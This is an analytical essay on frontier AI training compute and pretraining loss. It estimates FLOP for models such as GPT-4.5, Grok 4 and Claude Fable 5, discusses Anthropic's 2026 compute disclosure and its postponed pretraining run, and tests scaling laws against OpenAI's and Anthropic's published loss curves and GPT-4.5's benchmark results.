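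The estimates for xAI's models are less reliable. The forum post *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* describes GPT-4.5 as using nearly ten times GPT-4's compute, then repeats a claim that Grok 3 used "another OOM of compute", meaning another order of magnitude. Taken literally, that would put Grok 3 at about 100 times GPT-4's compute, or 2e27 FLOP, which is very unlikely. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 19 months to do that much computation at 40% utilisation, and xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, well under a year after it started up Colossus, its data centre in Memphis. Transformer reports suggestions that xAI had completed a 1e27 FLOP run by October 2025, but calls them dubious and notes that other estimates are closer to 1e26.

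Epoch's cost estimate for Grok 4 corresponds to about 3.6e26 FLOP, 18 times as much as GPT-4. Its median estimate for GPT-5 is 5e25 FLOP, only two and a half times as much as GPT-4, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

### Why a 1e27 run was out of reach in 2025

Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (the chips used for AI training) at the start of 2025, and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 H100s would finish that run in a little under five months. He also said that scaling up GPT-4's run a hundredfold would take 800,000 chips. That larger run would use 2e27 FLOP, and finishing it in the original 90 to 100 days would take 2.5 million A100s, or some 800,000 H100s, since he counts one H100 as about three A100s.

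OpenAI would have needed about 320,000 H100s to finish a 1e27 FLOP training run in three months. By one estimate, it was using 44% of its compute for inference, which left the equivalent of 280,000 GPUs for training and experiments together. The run would have taken all of those and some of the chips serving customers. In You's view, tying up even half the company's GPUs for three months "would be pretty irresponsible".

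The annual budget was less of an obstacle than freeing enough chips at the same time and in one place. At $2 per chip-hour, a 1e27 FLOP run costs about $1.4 billion, while Epoch, using projections reported by The Information, puts OpenAI's total spending on research compute in 2025 at about $9 billion. Colossus was thought to be the only data centre large enough for the run. Any other company would have had to split it across several sites, which is less efficient.

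These limits loosened in 2026. OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, is planned to hold about 400,000 newer Nvidia chips with a combined rated speed of 1e21 FLOP per second in BF16. At 40% utilisation, a cluster like that would finish a hundredfold run in about two months. The leading developers could also acquire more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably held less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A hundredfold run has therefore become feasible, but this doesn't show that anyone has done one.

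### Anthropic's correction of 4 December 2026

Outside analysts guessed that Claude Mythos Preview, the large model Anthropic announced in April 2026, used about 1e27 FLOP. They reasoned that Anthropic could set aside computing power equal to about 200,000 H100s, and that three months of FP8 training at 40% utilisation would then come to 1.3e27 FLOP. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the largest run Anthropic could have done with those chips, which may differ from the run it did.

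On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 1e26 FLOP, and many had used considerably less. He said this included models that had pushed the frontier of capabilities. IT之家 reported that Jared Kaplan's article on pretraining loss, published the same day, contains the same disclosure. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the figure also covers post-training.

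Since 1e26 FLOP is only five times GPT-4's compute, most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Larger runs were mostly not the reason they were better than their predecessors. Kaplan attributes the improvement chiefly to better algorithms, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his article. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 1e26 FLOP. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

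The choice of 1e26 as the dividing line is related to regulation, since California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use it to define frontier models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 1e25 for general-purpose models with systemic risk. McCandlish said that Anthropic had been recommending 1e25 since June and that the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*).

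No one outside Anthropic has published a check of the claim. Anthropic has some interest in looking efficient, and a low figure supports its argument that regulators should look beyond the size of single runs. But McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively, and he used it to argue for a rule that would cover more of Anthropic's own models. It seems reasonable to accept the statement as worded.

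The wording leaves a lot open, especially the word "most". Anthropic released many models in 2026, including small and mid-sized ones, so most of them could fall under 1e26 even if the largest did not. Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with larger runs for Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. The models that "pushed the frontier" could be earlier Opus versions. The statement also doesn't cover the unreleased models in Kaplan's charts, and the reports of it don't explain how Anthropic counts continued pretraining or text written by a larger model.

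Nesov first estimated that Anthropic initially trained the Opus 4 models with 3e26 FLOP in FP8, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. The next day he revised his guesses to 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion, 60 tokens per active parameter instead of 120, and BF16 instead of FP8. Those figures imply about 7e25 FLOP, or 25,000 H100s' worth. The FLOP estimate fell by a factor of four, but the hardware estimate only halved, because each chip does half as many operations per second in BF16 as in FP8.

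Nesov supposes that Fable 5 used 3e26 FLOP in BF16, 15 times as much as GPT-4. Mythos Preview may well be the same size. Anthropic gives both models a pretraining loss of 0.250, which would fit a shared base model but doesn't prove one. Nesov also supposes that methods developed since Fable 5's pretraining cut the compute needed for the same result to about a third. If so, Anthropic could now match Fable 5 with about 1e26 FLOP.

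The correction also suggests how accurate such estimates are. Nesov is careful and shows his working, but his revision shows he was off by a factor of four on models whose prices were public. An error that large in the other estimates would matter. If GPT-4.5 used a quarter of the 3e26 FLOP in the worked example, it used less than four times as much compute as GPT-4, and a modest improvement would be weak evidence about tenfold runs.

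| Run | Estimated FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | Source and its quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2e25 | 1 | Fair: leaked chip count and duration |
| GPT-4.5 | 2e26 to 3e26 | 10 to 15 | Fair to weak: naming convention, assumed cluster and rough cost all point the same way |
| Grok 3 | 1e26 to 1e27, the top end unlikely | 5 to 50 | Weak: conflicting outside claims |
| Grok 4 | About 3.6e26 | 18 | Weak: Epoch AI's cost estimate, converted at an assumed $2 per chip-hour |
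| GPT-5 | 5e25 | 2.5 | Fair: Epoch AI's median estimate |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown; guesses run from 3e26 to 1.3e27 | 15 to 65, or under 5 if it is among the "most" | Weak: the highest guess rests on available hardware |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3e26 | 15, or under 5 if it is among the "most" | Weak: Nesov's working figure |

### The run that Anthropic postponed

The next large run with a known date is Anthropic's. On 30 November 2026, in part 2 of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his two main reasons, which were to improve security around the model's weights (its trained parameters) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). Amodei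 said no incident had prompted the decision. ABC News also reported the announcement in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also built restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out. Either way, the postponement doesn't show whether larger runs pay off, because it was a decision about security and alignment.

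Amodei did not say how large the run would be. Nesov guesses about 1.5e27 FLOP in BF16, though he previously expected 6e27 in FP8. A run of 1.5e27 FLOP would use 75 times as much compute as GPT-4's, close to a hundredfold increase, and roughly five times his figure for Fable 5. If pretraining starts in January 2027 and takes three months, the base model will be ready in April at the earliest. Anthropic would still have to post-train it before anyone could compare its abilities with those of finished models.

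## What pretraining loss says about the returns

A developer can measure pretraining loss before any RL begins, so it is the most direct measure of what a pretraining run's compute achieved. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Companies rarely publish it, but OpenAI did on 22 November 2026 for its models since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic followed on 4 December with a series going back to Claude 1.

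### The two series

OpenAI measures loss on code from its own internal codebase. In remarks quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, the team behind it explained that the code has never been public, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it from the web. They called it the best held-out test they had.

The values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from Pachocki's post for OpenAI, which rounds them to two decimal places. 机器之心 gives the later values more precisely in its account of Kaplan's charts, and IT之家 reports the same figures for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. The perplexities follow from the losses.

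| Model | Date | Loss on OpenAI's code | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased OpenAI model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Anthropic's series, also from 机器之心, has much lower numbers.

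| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
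| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company uses its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Claude's lower numbers therefore don't mean that it predicts text three times as well as GPT.

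The choice of unit alone can make a large difference. OpenAI reports the average error per token. Another common unit, bits per byte, is the total error over a document divided by its length in bytes and converted from natural logarithms to base 2. A byte is one character in ordinary code. If the average token covers four bytes, GPT-4's 0.91 per token becomes 0.33 bits per byte, close to Anthropic's figure for Claude 1. The similarity doesn't show that Anthropic uses that unit, or that the two models were equally good.

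Both curves fall slowly until 2025 and faster in 2026. The loss of Anthropic's models fell by 0.034 in the two years from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview to the internal model of November 2026, it fell by 0.025 in seven months, or about 0.043 a year.

Microsoft has published the only figure that allows a direct comparison between companies. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said in a statement quoted by thezvi that the base model of MAI-2 has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set. Microsoft ran the test with OpenAI's permission and uses the same tokenizer. The result puts MAI-2 well ahead of GPT-4.5 and, by Suleyman's account, in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a FLOP figure for MAI-2, the result shows how good the base model is but not how much compute its training took.

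### What GPT-4.5's loss implies

Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4.5 is the closest we have to a public test of the scaling law at this size. OpenAI has given a loss for both, and GPT-4.5 probably used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. The calculation below applies the exponents from Hoffmann's group to OpenAI's losses, and was not made by OpenAI or METR.

Loss fell from 0.91 to 0.876, a drop of 0.034. If a tenfold run removes 30% of the reducible loss, then 0.034 is 30% of the reducible loss that GPT-4 had:

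reducible loss of GPT-4 = 0.034 / 0.30 ≈ 0.11

irreducible loss = 0.91 − 0.11 ≈ 0.80

The corrected exponents, under which a run with ten times the compute removes 34% of the reducible loss, give an irreducible loss of 0.81. No model should be able to go below that, yet GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and the unreleased model 0.732. The rounding of GPT-4's loss can't explain the conflict, because any value from 0.905 to 0.915 gives an irreducible loss above 0.78.

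The later models also put a limit on the floor. If all the losses are on the same scale, the floor must be below 0.732, so GPT-4 had at least 0.178 of reducible loss and GPT-4.5 removed at most 19% of it. The table shows the result for several possible floors. "Equivalent compute" is the increase in effective compute that would produce the same reduction in loss under the scaling law, and the ranges reflect the two sets of exponents.

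| Assumed floor | Reducible loss removed from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | Equivalent compute | Reducible loss removed from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 16% | about 3 times | 65% | about 400 to 900 times |
| 0.60 | 11% | about 2 times | 42% | about 20 to 30 times |
| 0.50 | 8% | 1.6 to 1.7 times | 31% | 8 to 11 times |
| 0.40 | 7% | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 24% | 5 to 6 times |

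On these figures, GPT-4.5 gained no more than the scaling law predicts for a fourfold increase in compute, whatever loss floor is assumed. OpenAI also had about two years between the runs to improve its methods, so effective compute should have grown more than tenfold, and the real shortfall would be even larger.

A change of tokenizer could account for much of this. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's series may not correct for the switch from the cl100k tokenizer, used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to o200k, used from GPT-4o onwards. With a vocabulary about twice as large, o200k tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the document as well as before.

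Suppose o200k needs 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would then be 0.91 / 0.95, or about 0.96, on the newer scale. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be 0.08 instead of 0.034, and the implied floor would be about 0.69, below every loss OpenAI has published. Even a 3% saving would lower the floor to 0.73. The 5% is only an illustration, and OpenAI may already have made the correction. But a small uncorrected difference would hide most of the normal return on a run ten times larger.

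Code may also follow a different exponent. Hoffmann's group fitted its law to general text, and OpenAI's test consists of one company's code. If the floor is 0.70, the two GPT losses imply a combined exponent of about 0.08, half the value from the original constants. A run 100 times larger would then remove only about 30% of the reducible loss.

A low exponent makes the later models harder to explain, though. If a tenfold increase in compute yields only what GPT-4.5 gained, the fall from 0.876 to 0.761 would take about 5,000 times GPT-4.5's compute with a floor of zero, and more with any higher floor. The cluster planned for Abilene would need about 80 years at 40% utilisation to supply that much compute, around 1e30 FLOP. Larger runs can't have produced the later fall at that rate, so either OpenAI found better methods or data, or GPT-4.5 was a poor guide to what its compute could do.

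The floor may have fallen. A fitted floor is the loss that one recipe approaches as its runs get larger, and if the training data differ from the test text, that loss can level off well above the true irreducible loss. A company can lower the floor by changing the data or the network's design. If so, 0.80 may have been about right for the methods behind GPT-4.5, the run delivered its full 30%, and later models went below 0.80 because OpenAI changed the recipe.

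The run may also have fallen short because it used less than ten times GPT-4's compute, had too little good data, or suffered engineering problems. A run with four times GPT-4's compute would just about match the table if the floor were close to 0.73, but only if OpenAI's methods had not improved at all since GPT-4. OpenAI could probably settle this question with its own forecast for the run. In *GPT 4.5*, a member of the team describes predictable test loss as one of the defining features of the GPT models. If the forecast was near 0.876, the run went as planned and the Chinchilla exponents are wrong for this test. A much lower forecast would point to a failure in the run.

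The tokenizer explanation needs the fewest assumptions, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. They do suggest that larger runs could still lower loss. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.026 to 0.028 lower than that of GPT-4o and o3, which were released before and after it, and the change from cl100k doesn't affect that comparison. According to thezvi, OpenAI's other models stayed close to GPT-4's loss until GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 was similar to GPT-4.5. So the larger run reached a loss that OpenAI's smaller models took roughly another year to match.

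Anthropic's series allows a looser check of the scaling law. The cost figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests about 2e25 FLOP, and Nesov's working figure for Fable 5, which has the same loss as Mythos Preview, is 3e26. Under the scaling law, this fifteenfold increase in compute should remove 34% to 38% of the reducible loss. Loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250, which implies a floor of 0.19 to 0.20. If Fable 5 used only 1e26 FLOP, the floor would be about 0.15 or 0.16. Both results are possible because they are below the best internal model's loss of 0.225. This is weak support for the scaling law, since a wide range of compute figures would have passed the same check. The check also ignores more than a year of improvements in methods.

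### The steep fall of 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR two days after they appeared. They plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the breakpoint and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit, so the steeper slope doesn't depend on it. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the acceleration as roughly 4 to 10 times.

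At the earlier rate, the fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken more than five years. It took 21 months.

The analysis covers 13 models, but probably fewer separate pretraining runs. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, as we would expect if OpenAI trained o1 from GPT-4o's base model. The range of 4 to 10 is therefore a better guide than the single figure of 7.1.

Release dates are also a poor substitute for compute. For most of 2024 and 2025, OpenAI chose to release models that were cheaper to run, such as GPT-5, instead of the largest it could train. If a company uses better methods to make its models smaller, its loss may not improve even though its methods are advancing quickly. When it goes back to larger base models, loss drops sharply, even if the relationship between compute and loss has not changed. Part of the bend in 2026 may reflect OpenAI's return to larger models.

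OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. It says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The post doesn't specify how much of the acceleration came from research and how much from compute. The loss curve can't separate them either, because a company that doubles the size of its run and makes its methods five times as efficient should reach the same loss as one that uses ten times the compute with the old methods.

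Anthropic puts more emphasis on algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that algorithms have improved so fast that total training compute is now a much worse guide to a model's ability than its pretraining loss. If most of the fall in loss had come from larger runs, compute and loss would be about equally good guides, so his claim suggests that much of Anthropic's improvement came from research. That research also needs compute, but its results don't show that a single larger run pays off.

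How much of the fall in OpenAI's loss must come from larger runs again depends on the floor. If the floor is 0.50, GPT-6.2 Astra's gain over GPT-4.5 is equivalent to using 8 to 11 times the effective compute. If the cost of a given result falls about fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, that would give a factor of 11 over those 21 months with no increase in spending. If the floor is 0.70, the same gain is equivalent to using at least several hundred times the effective compute. In that case, either better methods and larger runs both contributed a great deal, or methods improved much faster than Amodei assumed.

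### Whether the bend is real

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact, according to a one-line summary by thezvi. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and adds that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

A small test set makes each figure less certain. It is unlikely to produce a bend by itself, because every model predicts the same text, so an unrepresentative sample affects them all. A false acceleration would require something that helped the 2026 models in particular. They might have trained on more code, or on material that resembles OpenAI's codebase. If some of the test code came from OpenAI's own models, newer models trained on similar output would also predict it more easily. None of these explanations has been established. The change from cl100k to o200k came in 2024, so it can't have caused the bend, though it could make the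 years before the bend look flatter than they were.

Anthropic's figures are the best evidence that the acceleration is real, because they come from different models and a different test. Based on the dates and losses above, Anthropic's loss fell about 2.4 times as fast from April to November 2026 as it had from 2023 to early 2025, a smaller change than OpenAI's. MAI-2's loss of 0.819 also shows that a model trained by another company can do well on OpenAI's test, but this is weaker evidence because Microsoft works closely with OpenAI and has access to the test set. A measurement problem could well have exaggerated the sevenfold figure, but measurement problems are unlikely to explain the whole acceleration at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

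METR also found that the ECI had not sped up nearly as much as the fall in loss, 机器之心 reports, which suggests that the relationship between loss and ability is unstable. One reason is that the index measures finished models, and RL had already been raising their scores while loss stood still. The ECI could therefore rise at a steady rate even as the source of the gains shifted from RL to pretraining. Each reduction in loss may also bring less ability than it used to. Either way, it would be a mistake to read the loss curve as a sevenfold acceleration in AI progress.

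Pachocki expects the exchange rate to improve instead, citing mathematics as an example. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. thezvi accepts this account but says it doesn't show that the lower loss caused the results, since everything about the models was improving over the same period. Mathematics is also only one subject, and Pachocki chose it after seeing the results. A fairer test would be to name several subjects before the next drop in loss.

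### Other things that move the number

The choice of test text matters most. OpenAI acknowledges that loss on code would be a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what those models trained on. Newer models could have a similar problem if developers add more code to the training data, since loss on a codebase may then fall much faster than loss on history, medicine or conversation. OpenAI sensibly chose the codebase because it relies on that test most, but results on ordinary prose would show whether the improvement is general.

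Training details can change the loss without making the finished model any worse. Kaplan gives several examples in arguing against a limit on loss, according to 机器之心. A developer could alter how the learning rate shrinks at the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective. It could replace next-token prediction with something like text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps. It could also let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training data. Kaplan worries that companies would do these things to comply with a limit, since they would lose little by it when customers don't pay for low pretraining loss.

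No such limit existed when the two companies produced their figures, so deliberate distortion is not the main concern. But a developer might make any of these changes for ordinary technical reasons, and the effect on the curve would be the same. The learning-rate schedule has already led researchers to give mistaken advice, in 2020, to put most extra compute into larger models.

Pretraining may also become harder to separate from later stages. Pachocki concedes that better algorithms can blur the distinction between training phases, and Kaplan notes that a developer could move some ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. A base model's loss would then reflect only part of the developer's training on text prediction.

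Suleyman suggests that companies may need to report bits per byte, so that a change of tokenizer no longer affects the result. They would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on. Those steps would make different companies' base models comparable but would not measure the return on compute. To measure that, a company would have to publish the loss and FLOP for runs of several sizes that used the same data mix, tokenizer and methods. OpenAI probably has such a series, since the GPT-4.5 team speaks of predicting test loss in advance.

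## Judging GPT-4.5 and the other large runs of 2025

GPT-4.5's pretraining loss on OpenAI's internal code was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. That figure wasn't public when the model came out in February 2025, and most people judged GPT-4.5 by its price and its scores against newer, smaller models. Gary Marcus called it "a nothing burger". Whether such verdicts are evidence about larger training runs depends on which model people compared GPT-4.5 with.

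### From Orion to GPT-4.5

OpenAI's internal name for GPT-4.5 was Orion. In May 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff he expected it to be significantly better than the company's last flagship. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* collects less hopeful reports from that November. Employees who had used or tested Orion told The Information that it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. One said it was better at language tasks but perhaps not at coding. Bloomberg, as quoted by the economics site Econlib, reported that OpenAI had finished a first round of training in September, and that Orion had missed the company's performance target and did badly on coding questions it had not been trained on. Altman posted on X that "there is no wall."

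The employees' standard was demanding, because GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. If each tenfold increase in compute brings the same improvement, a single tenfold increase should bring only a little over half of the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Two former employees said that OpenAI had meant Orion, the model released as GPT-4.5, to be GPT-5, but that it never improved enough across the board to justify the name (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*). Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, told the technology journalist Kantrowitz that the company can predict how much a model will improve with ten times the compute and better efficiency, and that this model matched what a "4.5" should be. These accounts may both be true, since OpenAI's naming convention treats a tenfold increase in compute as half a version, even if staff had hoped to call the model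 GPT-5. But Chen was launching a product and gave no forecast that an outsider could check.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview". Altman warned that it was not a reasoning model and "won't crush benchmarks". The company was short of chips, so only developers and subscribers paying $200 a month got it at first. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o (Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). Willison paid $2.11 for a summary of one long discussion thread. The model was also slow, taking 112 seconds to produce a simple drawing of a pelican on a bicycle.

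The price was less extraordinary by 2023 standards. Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, notes in his review *GPT 4.5* that the standard version of the original GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4.5 therefore cost 2.5 times as much as the model it was meant to succeed. That is a little less than the 3.2-fold rise in compute per token expected from a training run with ten times the compute. Customers saw a far larger price increase because they were comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o.

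OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) originally stated that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model", but the company deleted that line within hours. The document explained that the model had no new frontier capabilities compared with OpenAI's reasoning models and scored below them on most of the company's tests for dangerous abilities.

OpenAI warned in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) that it might not keep offering the model through its API, the service that lets developers build on it. About six weeks later, it announced that it would withdraw the model from the API, as the blogger tmychow recalls in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. The withdrawal is evidence on the value claim, because OpenAI had better uses for its chips at that price, but it doesn't show whether the larger run had made the model more capable.

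### The scores and the informal tests

OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model set to think for a long time. The last column, which did not come from OpenAI, gives the share of GPT-4o's failures that GPT-4.5 eliminated, which makes it easier to compare tests with very different starting scores.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) | GPT-4o's failures removed |
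|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% | 39% |
| GPQA (doctoral-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 38% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 30% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% | 19% |
| MMMU (questions about images) | 69.1% | 74.4% | not given | 17% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% | 12% |
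| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% | 11% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all seven tests, improving most at recalling facts and answering science questions and least at programming. On PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people, GPT-4.5's accuracy was 78%, compared with 28% for GPT-4o and 55% for the reasoning model o1. Better factual recall is an expected result of adding parameters, because a larger network has more room to store facts. It is less relevant to the early AGI forecasts, which depend on models that can program and do research.

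Jaime Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, said at the time that a tenfold increase in training compute had typically raised GPQA scores by about 10 percentage points. GPT-4.5 scored nearly 18 points higher than GPT-4o, and he remarked that people were still not impressed.

Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of cases, depending on the type of query. For comparison, Nathan Labenz, a podcast host, recalled that testers had preferred the original GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 only about 70% of the time.

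Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had access to GPT-4.5 for a few days before its release. In notes that Willison quotes, he found everything a little better, but in ways that were hard to point to. He said that testing it felt like an event two years earlier, where he and others had struggled to find prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. The move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was also a half step in OpenAI's numbering, and few people now describe GPT-4 as a disappointment. Karpathy's impression therefore fits steady returns better than falling ones, though sceptics could cite it as faint praise for ten times the compute.

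He then posted answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o to five prompts and let his followers vote. GPT-4o won four of the five rounds. If every round were a coin toss, GPT-4o would do at least that well 19% of the time, so the poll is weak evidence that people preferred the smaller model. Lambert also suspects that OpenAI had trained the latest version of GPT-4o on output from Orion. If so, part of GPT-4o's success in the poll came from the large run.

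### How the comparison changes the verdict

| Compared with | How GPT-4.5 did | What differs besides pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4 | Much better | Two years of progress in methods and post-training |
| GPT-4o | Better on every test in OpenAI's table | GPT-4o's compute is unknown, and OpenAI kept refining the model |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet | Reportedly worse at coding | Company, data, methods and price |
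| o1 and o3-mini | Worse at mathematics, better at recalling facts | RL and inference compute |

The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, seems the natural baseline for GPT-4.5, which was trained with ten times as much compute. But OpenAI left the original GPT-4 out of the table, and independent scores are scarce. Epoch AI could not get results for that first release on GPQA or on two sets of mathematics problems, and had to use later versions of GPT-4.

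METR's time horizons allow a rough comparison of GPT-4.5 with earlier models. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's horizon at 25 times GPT-4's, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, so GPT-4's was about five and a half minutes. OpenAI reports METR's estimate for GPT-4.5 as around 30 minutes, about 5.5 times as long. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, with about 70 times the compute, or roughly a sevenfold gain per tenfold increase in compute. On this measure, GPT-4.5 fell slightly short of the earlier rate. The GPT-4.5 estimate is rough because METR had only seven days with an early version of the model and ran it with software designed for o1. Better post-training also contributed to both gains, so neither isolates the effect of pretraining.

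Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o comes closest to isolating the effect of pretraining. Both models answer without a long chain of thought and have training data ending in October 2023, and OpenAI says it used similar post-training methods for both. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute GPT-4o took. Epoch AI's estimates for the period suggest that it could have taken up to three times as much as GPT-4. If it did, GPT-4.5 might have used only about three times as much compute as GPT-4o, and its gains would be more impressive than they look. OpenAI had also spent nine months refining GPT-4o by the time it released GPT-4.5, and a small, fast model is easier to refine.

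GPT-4.5 also benefited from a newer architecture and new post-training techniques. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI trained Orion partly on text written by GPT-4 and o1. Text from o1, a reasoning model, could raise scores in mathematics and science, two of the areas where GPT-4.5 gained most, whatever the size of the run. It would do less to explain GPT-4.5's factual recall, which was also well ahead of o1's.

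Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, informally called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that this was "a big disaster" from the company's perspective. GPT-4.5 also trailed other models on a coding benchmark from Aider, a programming tool. It scored 45%, while Claude 3.6 Sonnet's successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 60% without extended thinking. DeepSeek V3 scored 48%, after a pretraining run that used perhaps a sixtieth of GPT-4.5's compute.

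These results are unfavorable to the larger run, but they have the same limitation as Hooker's comparisons of small and large models, because the developers differed in their methods as well as their compute. Among OpenAI's own models, GPT-4o scored 23% on Aider's benchmark and the larger GPT-4.5 scored nearly double that.

GPT-4.5 looks worst when compared with reasoning models. It scored 36.7% on AIME, while o3-mini scored 87.3%. This comparison mainly helps a company decide where to spend its next dollar, and in early 2025 the best choice was plainly reinforcement learning, at least for mathematics. But the gap doesn't measure how much GPT-4.5 gained from its size, because OpenAI gave o3-mini a kind of training that GPT-4.5 never received and let it think for longer.

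A sceptic can reasonably ask why OpenAI didn't give its most expensive model the same RL, since it had every reason to build on a base model it thought excellent. One answer is that RL and long chains of thought would both have been very expensive with a model whose output was priced at 15 times GPT-4o's. If that is the reason, the claim about the model's ability can stand, but the model was too expensive to be useful with the hardware of the time.

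### The extrapolation from Llama 3

tmychow took a different approach and estimated what GPT-4.5 ought to have scored. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Because the releases were so close together, tmychow assumes that Meta's methods barely improved between them, so that differences in score mostly reflect pretraining compute. The fitted trend is log-linear:

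score = a + b × log₁₀(C)

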